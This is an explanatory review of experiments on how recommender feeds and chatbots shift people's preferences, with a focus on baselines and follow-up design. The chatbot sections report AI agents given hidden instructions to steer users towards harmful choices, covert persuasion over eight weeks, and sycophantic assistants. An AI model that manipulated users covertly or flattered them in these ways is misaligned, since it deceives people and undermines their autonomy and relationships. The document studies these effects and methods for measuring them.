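*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) studied the real YouTube without experimenting on any viewers. A counterfactual bot is a program that logs in like an ordinary user, replays a real person's viewing history, and then departs from it. The histories came from a large US panel whose desktop browsing was recorded from October 2021 to December 2022.

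For each of 125 viewers, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube decide. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

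"preference" = partisanship of the real viewer's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The difference was positive on average under all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news (an effect size below 0.2) and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. The heaviest viewers of far-right news therefore watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have led them to. This is evidence against the rabbit-hole story, at least for the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

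In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They persisted on the homepage, and did so longer for bots with the 120-video history.

The difference is not a pure measure of preference, because the viewer's desires are only one influence on what she watched. Her next 60 videos may also reflect links from friends, channels she already subscribed to, and whatever YouTube had recommended in earlier years. A bot that clicks on the top recommendation has no desires, so it shows only what YouTube offers to someone with a given history. To find *q*, her preference in the absence of the system, a researcher would have to remove the recommender and keep the person, whereas the bот experiment removes the person and keeps the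 recommender. The figure of 30 videos likewise measures how soon YouTube's sidebar stops responding to an old interest, not how long a person's interest lasts.

Bots are still useful for measuring exposure, which people can't report accurately. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used them to find that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican, and checked whether differences in the videos' popularity could explain the skew. But only a study with human participants can show whether a skew like that changes anyone's mind.

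### Hostile posts on X

Experiments on a real feed usually need the platform's cooperation. Researchers rarely get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment without it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. Their participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts on X before they appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

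The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feeds of one random group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed the same. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party before and after, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

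People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that shifts of this size match three or more years of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

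About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Asking users whether their feed had influenced them would therefore have missed most of the effect, which is a good reason to want their answers from before the exposure. The final survey was the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted. The anger and sadness people reported while scrolling changed during the week, but the final survey found no significant difference in either.

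Participants in this experiment gave their earlier answers before their feeds were reordered, but they were all already using X. Some of their coldness towards the other party may have come from years of seeing X's ordinary feed. The experiment shows how a week of different posts affects existing users, but it can't show how they would feel if they had never joined.

### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

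An obvious way to test whether an ordinary feed influences people is to switch off its algorithm. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

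Bagchi and colleagues later objected, in a letter to *Science*, that Meta had changed its usual algorithm during the experiment as part of emergency measures against misinformation around the election. If so, the comparison group's feed contained less misinformation than usual. The randomised comparison would still be sound for those months, but it might understate the algorithm's effects at other times.

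In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation for the null result: the algorithm might have effects that continue after it is switched off. They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people in each group switched feeds and others did not.

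Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. That group was about three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. The results for individual questions show the same pattern.

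| Feed before and during the experiment | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Negative about President Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, switched to algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, switched to chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

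After seven weeks on the algorithm, the new arrivals had opinions much like those of people who had been on it all along.

The last column of the table shows the likely mechanism. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts. Some people who switched to it began following conservative activists. Those accounts stay followed until the user removes them, and the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers calculated that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who tried the algorithm and then switched back would therefore see a different chronological feed from the one they had before.

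This could also explain the null result at Meta, since Facebook and Instagram users who were taken off the algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to. People who quit a platform stop seeing those accounts too, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook did reduce political polarisation.

The evidence for persistence is indirect, though. The researchers compared users who had chosen the chronological feed with users who had mostly accepted the default, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The two groups may react differently to the same posts. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control,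 could explain some of the asymmetry. The opinion shifts also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

If the mechanism is right, switching a system off is a poor way to recover the no-system baseline. Suppose a researcher wants to know what long-standing users of the algorithm would think without it. She moves a random half of them to the chronological feed, finds no difference after seven weeks, and concludes that *q* equals *r*, their present opinion. Results from people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm suggest she could be wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation or more. An old copy of each user's list of followed accounts would let her rebuild the earlier feed, but seeing it might not return users to their earlier opinions.

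An earlier record of opinions would have helped more, but the experiment has only a partial one. The researchers asked about party allegiance and feelings towards the parties both before and after, and neither changed. They asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only afterwards, and the groups differed on these. The comparison between groups is still sound, but nobody can say what these users thought about those topics before, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be too small to detect in one person even with an earlier record.

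Of the measures in these political experiments, the ranking of policy priorities comes closest to measuring a preference in the strict sense. Participants put issues in order, and those who switched to the algorithm moved issues such as immigration and crime further up. By contrast, warmth towards a party is a feeling, and calling an investigation unacceptable is a judgment that may depend on beliefs about the facts. But as with Marta and her pension, even a new order of priorities may reflect only a new belief, such as that crime is rising.

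### Do clicks show what is good for users?

The oldest entries in a platform's logs of user choices may not show what users wanted before the system influenced them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) give a reason for doubt that would apply even to a perfectly accurate log. They describe the usual justification for recommender systems as a claim about welfare. A system estimates a user's preferences from her behaviour and recommends items that satisfy them, which is supposed to make her better off. They argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are connected, and that they rely on economic theories which behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. It is therefore unclear whether platforms have genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences, meaning the ones whose satisfaction makes someone's life go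 better.

Several of the experiments support the first part of this argument, about inferring preferences from choices. On the copy of YouTube, viewing shifted with the list of recommendations while attitudes hardly changed. A system that read the extra conservative videos people watched as evidence of a growing conservative taste would have mistaken the effect of its own recommendations for a change in taste. In the anchoring experiments, the system's predictions were partly self-fulfilling. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' formula for "preference" includes anything that makes a viewer depart from the recommendations, even a link from a friend.

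Logs still contain information about preferences. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side more often than chance under both kinds of list, and heavy viewers of far-right news watched more of it than YouTube was offering them. These choices reflect real preferences, but identifying them from a log requires knowing what else was on the screen, so a list of clicks is much less useful if it omits the items the user passed over.

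The link between preference and welfare is harder to test, but the experiment with hostile posts comes close. Participants who saw fewer of them rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale while using X, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. The researchers found no significant difference in how often people opened X, how long they spent there, or how often they reposted or liked posts. By those measures, the two feeds would have looked about equally good, although one made people angrier. The experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences in behaviour. Some people would also rather be angry and informed than calm, but the platform couldn't have learned that from their likes.

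In the experiment on X's algorithm, switching the algorithm on made people use the platform more, a success by the platform's usual measures. It also changed some of their opinions, but had no significant effect on how satisfied they said they were with their lives. Some users started following activists the algorithm had shown them. Each follow is a real choice, but it looks the same in the log whether the user has found a writer she values or picked up a habit she would rather not have.

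## Do conversations with chatbots change what people want?

A few minutes with a chatbot can change the preferences people report, and randomised experiments leave little doubt that the conversation is the cause. Some changes fade within minutes, while others are still measurable weeks later. Most of the experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they are better evidence about the effects of particular kinds of chatbot than about what people would want if they had never used one.

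Researchers can estimate *q*, a person's present preference without the system, from any randomised comparison group, but what "without" means depends on what that group did instead. Suppose researchers give some nurses an assistant that argues for better-paid jobs. If the other nurses get nothing, the difference between the groups combines the effect of the arguments with the effects of using an assistant at all and of spending an evening thinking about work. If the other nurses talk to an ordinary assistant for the same length of time, only the effect of the arguments is left. If they talk to a careers adviser who makes the same case, the difference shows whether the arguments have a different effect when they come from a machine.

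### Ten minutes with a "thinking partner"

One dilemma in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, close to Marta's, is whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a city one prefers with a partner who likes it there. The researchers asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set personal interests against obligations to other people. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a 19-item questionnaire about their own values. Its three versions measured the same values with different items. The researchers varied the order of the versions and the dilemmas so that a more provocative dilemma could not explain a difference between groups.

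Nobody used AI for the first dilemma. For the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. Everyone worked on the third dilemma without AI.

The main score was the importance a person gave to independence, new experiences, success and status, minus the importance she gave to security, tradition and other people's welfare. The researchers used difference-in-differences, subtracting the reading group's change in this score from each conversation group's.

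Between the first and second questionnaires, the effect was a shift towards personal interests of 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), depending on the model. Nearly all of it came from higher ratings for success and status, and people did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the conversation groups differed from the reading group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

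The gap closed because scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the conversation groups and rose by 0.11 in the reading group. The reading group's rise accounts for about a third of the change. All the groups ended slightly more focused on personal interests than they began, perhaps because of the dilemmas or the repeated questionnaires. Without the reading group for comparison, this drift would have looked like a lasting effect of the AI.

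The experiment estimates the combined effect of live conversation and the extra time it took, not the total effect of consulting an AI, because the reading group also read AI text. That text restated considerations already in the dilemma. If reading them changed people's values, subtracting the reading group's change removes that effect. People who had a conversation spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma, compared with about 9 minutes for those who read the text. A few more minutes of thinking about a stranger's career might make success seem more important even without an AI.

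### Choosing whom to confide in

In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI over a human stranger for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

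People's earlier choices suggest that most of the gap in these figures comes from people who stopped preferring AI after talking to a human, rather than from people who came to prefer AI after talking to one. In the AI group, 358 of 529 people (67.7%) had preferred an AI from the start, and that share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, the share fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, or about 17 points. The comparison is rough because the later question asked about a future experience and a "human stranger". If the new wording made AI less popular in both groups, talking to an AI had a larger effect than 2 points. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of the wording and leaves about 19 points, but it can't show which conversation changed people's preferences. For that, the researchers would have needed a third group who talked to nobody.

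The conversations also changed what people believed about their options. People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had feared. Since fear of judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing an AI, some of these people now had less reason to choose one. They may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and changed their minds about where to find one.

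The same researchers ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned a third of participants personal topics and another third non-personal topics, and let the rest discuss whatever they liked. On the first and last days, they asked participants who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, with the option to select both a chatbot and a human.

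| Assigned topic | Chatbot, day 1 | Chatbot, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the shift to conversations that turned personal, but the results from the open-ended group complicate that conclusion. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and less than 10% in the open-ended group, yet support for the chatbot rose by almost the same amount in both. Either a few personal conversations produce most of the effect, or being able to choose the subject also matters.

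Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial isolates the effect of the assigned topic, not the effect of using a chatbot for a month. The non-personal group may not be a valid substitute for a group that used no AI, even though its preferences barely changed. If other influences were making chatbots more popular as confidants that month, using ChatGPT for non-personal topics could have had an opposite effect that offset them.

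Random assignment should have made the groups alike, but on day 1 the chatbot's share was already 11 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. One possible explanation is dropout. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis leaves out more than 60%, many because they missed surveys or daily tasks. If people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT gave up sooner when assigned personal topics, those who stayed would have looked keener on chatbots from the start. The researchers adjusted for the day 1 answers and still found a difference between the groups, but this adjustment can't account for how the people who left would have changed.

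### Hidden aims and open persuasion

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants rated four responses to a hypothetical problem, discussed the problem with an AI agent, and rated the responses again. Comparing the two sets of ratings showed which way each person had moved. One response was good for them and three were harmful, such as buying an excessive product or blaming themselves for a conflict. Some agents tried to help, while others had hidden instructions to steer people towards a harmful response, with or without a set of psychological tactics.

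In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with a manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with a manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, the paper reports a rate of 28.3% in its results section and 35.8% in its abstract. The tactics hardly affected how often people switched.

On either figure, more than a quarter of the financial cases with the neutral agent ended in a switch to a harmful option. Without that group, readers might have blamed manipulation for the entire 60%. But the neutral agent also gave useful advice. People moved to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral agent, compared with about 5% with the manipulative agents. The experiment therefore compares a harmful adviser with a helpful one, and that difference is probably larger than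 the difference between a harmful adviser and none. Most participants described the manipulative agents as helpful, so their own accounts of the conversation would not have been reliable evidence of its effect.

A chatbot in everyday use has fewer chances to persuade, because the user decides what to talk about. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third used the ordinary chatbot too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), while the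 single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 (21 percentage points).

Both figures measure the effect of the added persuasion. Let *u* be the effect of eight weeks with the ordinary chatbot, compared with no chatbot, and *s* the additional effect of the covert arguments. The covert group moves by *u* + *s* and the comparison group by *u*, so the difference is *s*, whatever the size of *u*. If eight weeks of ordinary use had moved everyone by 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would still have produced an estimate of 0.034. Measuring *u* would have required a group without a chatbot.

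The small average might also reflect larger effects on a few people. If only a tenth of users brought up the policy, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, about as large as the effect of the open conversation. That would still support Kalla's main conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots cannot force users into persuasive conversations. But it would be less reassuring about subjects that users raise every evening, as Marta does with her career.

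When an AI does try to persuade someone in conversation, it is very good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. This suggests that the advantage comes largely from how much information an AI can supply in a few minutes. A human comparison group isolates that advantage, but it does not show how much of the persuasion is peculiar to AI in any other sense, since a sufficiently fast human might have the same effect.

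Most of these experiments measure what people say they think or would do, but some also measure what they actually do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies with 14,779 UK adults in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations had sizeable effects on whether they signed. A signature or a donation is harder to dismiss as careless than an answer on a questionnaire. But people made these choices straight after the conversation, and the preferences behind them may not have lasted until the next morning.

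### Flattering and personalised assistants

Sycophantic AI readily affirms whatever its users think. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested its effects over three weeks on 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI for the study.

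People were generally more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than an AI. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating their interactions with others at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with other people. The comparison isolates the effect of flattery well because the researchers gave all the models the same instructions on tone and format. It does not show how a neutral AI affects the same preferences, but a comparison with the group without AI could.

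In a separate experiment with 592 participants in the same paper, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than people who had talked to a neutral AI. This shift is harder to explain as the result of new information, because they had learned nothing new about that friend, partner or relative. The AI had apparently changed the standard by which they judged other people.

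Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked whether it matters how much an AI knows about its user. For five days, 992 people talked to a model about relationships. The model either remembered their previous conversations, had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or had no personal information about them. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But several other changes, including in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it, were similar in every group, and the researchers attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

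That explanation is plausible, but random assignment supports it less than it supports the findings about personalisation. All three groups talked to an AI every day, but they also answered the same questions and thought about their relationships every day, and they got used to the study. Any of these could have caused a change that all the groups share. A group that spent the same time writing in a diary would help to separate them.

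### Activated values, new information and lasting change

Suppose Marta's rating of short hours falls from 8 to 4 during an evening with her assistant. There are at least three possible explanations. The conversation might have made her think about money, so that it counts for more while she is answering. She might have learned something about the jobs, such as the terms of the pension. Or she might now care less about short hours even when she isn't thinking about money and has learned nothing about either job.

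*Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that its participants' values were only briefly activated. It draws on research suggesting that the general order of a person's values changes over years, while the values that guide a particular judgment depend on the situation. Recently activated ideas affect the next judgment and then lose their influence. On this account, the participants still had their old priorities during the conversation, but success was temporarily more prominent.

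Preference changes that come from learning should last longer, because people can remember a fact after they stop thinking about it. Conversations seem to persuade people largely through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that dialogues about conspiracy theories had much less effect when the AI could not use facts or reasoned counterarguments. But some of what people learn is false, and a preference based on a made-up product feature may last only until the person gets the product and finds the feature missing.

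Follow-ups show that the effects of chatbot conversations can last for weeks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a placebo group with people who had discussed immigration with a chatbot that argued for it, both immediately afterwards and five weeks later. In an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign, Harris supporters moved towards Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), and some of the experiment's initial opinion shifts remained weeks later (PsyPost).

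| Subject of the conversation | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's dilemmas | 0.37 to 0.51 SD | −0.07 to 0.10 SD, one task later |
| Immigration | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points, five weeks later |
| Presidential candidates | Almost 4 points out of 100 | About a third of the initial shift, weeks later |

The conversations differed in purpose as well as subject. The models in the first row were instructed not to recommend anything, while the others argued for a position and could supply reasons that people might remember. People may also shift more on questions they have thought about less. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in the same research on elections was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

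Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes a study in which Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 people to judge a series of moral scenarios. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their mind and four with a neutral one. Their judgments moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The neutral conversations produced no change. Since each person talked to both chatbots, a bad mood or a difficult fortnight should have affected both sets of scenarios. But if the persuasive chatbot changed people's general moral outlook, their judgments of the other four scenarios would change too, and the design would miss that part of its influence. The growth in the effect also needs to be replicated, given such a small sample. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea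 that chatbots only activate values for a few minutes.

### Which follow-ups would tell them apart?

One later measurement can show whether an effect has shrunk, but not whether it will keep shrinking. The effect on immigration attitudes fell from 0.363 to 0.206 in five weeks. If it is fading at a constant percentage rate, it halves about every six weeks and will be about 0.05 after eighteen weeks. If instead a temporary part disappeared in the first few days and the rest is permanent, it will still be 0.206. Both patterns fit the two measurements, so more measurements are needed to tell them apart.

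*Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes a study with a better follow-up schedule. Participants discussed legal markets in kidneys or free trade with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early model by current standards, and reported their attitudes immediately and after one, seven and eighteen weeks. All four of the chatbot's styles of argument shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week, but only arguments in the form of stories had a lasting effect. That result may be due to chance, since the study tested four styles at several dates, but the later follow-ups could reveal a slow fade that a single follow-up at one week would miss.

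Follow-ups also need to continue after people stop using the chatbot. In the trial of sycophantic AI, the change in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and persisted for three weeks, but participants were talking to the AI throughout. The 28-day ChatGPT trial also ended on the last day of use. A lasting change would look the same in these data as a temporary one that each new conversation renewed. To tell them apart, researchers could end access halfway through for a randomly chosen group of participants and keep questioning everyone.

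Changing the situation in which people answer also helps. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the last questionnaire came after both a delay and a new dilemma, so either could have ended the effect. Asking half the participants about the old dilemma again would separate these explanations. If the shift returned, that would show the delay alone had not erased it. A change in someone's values should appear in choices the conversation didn't cover. If Marta really cares less about free time, she should be more willing to give up holiday for money, not just to take the city job.

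Researchers need a different test when the assistant may have given users new information. They could describe every outcome fully, including details such as the pension and the commute, and ask people to rank the outcomes. If users and non-users then give the same ranking, the assistant changed users' beliefs about the jobs but not their preferences between outcomes. Researchers could also give non-users the same facts in a leaflet. If that closes the gap between the groups, the facts were enough to explain it. If a gap remains, the conversation had some further effect, though it may only have made the facts easier to believe.

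Researchers need at least one measurement from before the conversation to tell whether people returned to their old preferences or settled on new ones. Even then, a group average can hide lasting changes in individuals. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, for example, the average shift had almost disappeared by the third questionnaire, but people in the conversation groups now differed less from one another in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Following individuals would reveal more, but only with many measurements of each person.

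Even a brief preference can have lasting consequences. If Marta accepts the city job during an evening with her assistant, the contract will still bind her when short hours matter to her again. By a questionnaire the following March, she might be back to rating short hours at 8, and the record would show no change. To detect this influence, researchers would have to measure her preferences close to when she decides and compare her decision with what she wanted a week before and a week after.

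## What can be done when no record predates the exposure?

Marta answered her panel's questions three months before she first used an assistant. Most people have no such record, and many children never will, because they encountered AI before anyone asked what they wanted. Researchers then have to use old panel surveys on other topics, rely on people's memories, persuade users to stop using AI for a while, or simulate the missing answers.

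### Why clean records are scarce

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a questionnaire from 2021 is a fair baseline for judging how a chatbot affected someone's preferences in 2025. But it seldom shows what they preferred before any AI system influenced them, because by 2021 most people had long been using the recommender systems of YouTube, Facebook or Netflix.

The number of people who could still provide a clean record is also shrinking. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% used chatbots, about half of them daily. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% of US children aged 9 to 17 had used some form of AI by March. In Britain, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, also reports higher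 use among children than adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact figures.

| Group | Use chatbots | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults under 30 | 66% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults 65 and over | 23% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US children aged 9 to 12 | 58% | Common Sense Media |
| US children aged 16 to 17 | 77% | Common Sense Media |
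| UK adults, past six months | 64% | Telecompaper |
| UK children aged 11 to 17, past six months | 81% | Telecompaper |

Some children start using AI before they have many settled preferences to record. In a survey covered by THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% of parents of children aged eight or under said their child had used AI for school-related learning. A seven-year-old who wants to be a vet may want to be a footballer a few days later, so her answer is hardly a settled preference that an AI could later displace. By the time she has firmer wishes, an AI may have helped to form them. In Common Sense Media's survey, 49% of the young AI users had asked an AI for advice on decisions about their future or goals. For children who start this early, the earlier-preference baseline, *p*, barely exists, so researchers can only ask about *q*, what the children would want now if they had grown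 up without the system.

Adults who don't use chatbots are an imperfect source for *q* because they are an unusual group and many have some exposure to AI. They tend to be older and have lower incomes, and six in ten told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while only 49% used chatbots. At least 11% of all adults must therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of the apparent non-users. Another 10% of adults weren't sure whether they read the summaries. Even people who avoid both can be exposed indirectly through friends and colleagues who don't.

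Old surveys also tend not to cover the preference in question. Marta's case is an exception, because respondents to the US General Social Survey were ranking short hours against high income and other job features as early as the 1970s. But nobody was asking people then whether they would rather confide in a machine or a friend.

### What goes wrong in long-running panels

Panels that began before ChatGPT's release are still the best source of older records. But people drop out of them, which distorts the results most when the dropouts are the people whose preferences changed.

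Suppose 1,000 panel members who use assistants all rate short hours at 7. Over the next year, 200 of them fall to 3 and take demanding jobs in the city, while the other 800 stay at 7. The true average change is −0.8. The new jobs leave little time for questionnaires, so 150 of the 200 stop answering, compared with 80 of the 800. That leaves 770 members, of whom 50 fell by four points, and the average change among them is

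(50 × −4) / 770 = −0.26

Dropout hides two thirds of the shift, even though 77% of members came back. Statisticians often correct for dropout by giving extra weight to remaining members who resemble those who left. That can't help here if they know only the leavers' first answers, because everyone's first answer was the same.

Organisations also change their survey questions. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned survey that defines news more broadly and asks about the past month instead of "nowadays". Reported news consumption rose on every platform as a result, and Ofcom advises caution when comparing the results with earlier years. A researcher who overlooked the redesign might have attributed the rise to AI summaries. Even the growth of AI use is hard to measure exactly. Before 2026, for example, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever*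 used one.

People can also come to interpret the same question differently. Marta may have rated the importance of short hours an 8 when her idea of a long week was a colleague's 45 hours. After months of reading about surgeons who work 80, she might rate the same wish a 5. One remedy is to have her also rate, on the same scale, how important short hours are to a fictional person, such as Ana, who turned down a promotion to be home by four. If Marta answers 7 one year and 4 the next, she is probably using the scale differently, since Ana's story hasn't changed. The remedy fails if Marta has come to read the story differently, for instance by deciding that Ana was just afraid of the new job.

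Being in a panel may itself affect people's views. By her fifth questionnaire, Marta may have a view about hours and pay mainly because somebody asks her for one every March. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing long-standing members with people answering for the first time, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

### Age, period and birth cohort

Even in a panel with no dropout and perfect questions, it is hard to separate three influences on what people want: their age, what is happening in the world that year (the period), and when they were born (the cohort). This is because a person's age equals the current year minus their birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third.

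Suppose the average rating of short hours falls by 0.1 every year, and that within any one year people of all ages give the same average rating. Something about the period, such as AI, may be lowering everyone's rating by 0.1 a year. Or people may lose 0.1 for each year they age, while each birth year starts out 0.1 lower than the one before. Then a 50-year-old has lost two points more to ageing than a 30-year-old, but the 30-year-old was born 20 years later and started two points lower, so they give the same rating. Next year both will give a rating 0.1 lower. The two explanations predict the same ratings every year, but the second doesn't involve AI. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that ageing has no effect on this preference.

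Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones. If ratings had been flat for decades and then dropped at every age after 2022, gradual ageing couldn't explain the drop. But inflation was also high around then, and many people were reconsidering their jobs after the pandemic. ChatGPT also became available to much of the world at once, whereas Facebook reached US colleges at different times.

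The effects of first using AI at a young age are also hard to separate from the effects of being born later. Somebody born in 2015 could first have used ChatGPT at seven, and somebody born in 1975 at 47. If the younger group wants different things at 30, researchers will not be able to test whether early exposure is the cause by comparing them with people born in 2015 who first used chatbots in middle age, because they will not find any. They will need to compare people born in the same year who first used AI at different ages, such as students at schools in the same city that adopted AI tutors at different times.

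### Memory

When no record exists, the obvious option is to ask people what they used to want. In an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973, high school students gave their opinions on a range of issues, including busing to integrate schools. They later discussed busing in small groups. In each group, a student secretly working for the researchers argued against the view the others shared, and many of the others changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check.

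Students who had not had the discussion remembered their original answers well. Students who had taken part remembered theirs as being close to their new views, and those among them who had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it.

Gregory Markus found a similar pattern over a much longer period. Members of a US panel gave their views on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall their earlier answers. Markus reported in 1986 that their recollections depended more on their 1982 views than on what they had actually said in 1973.

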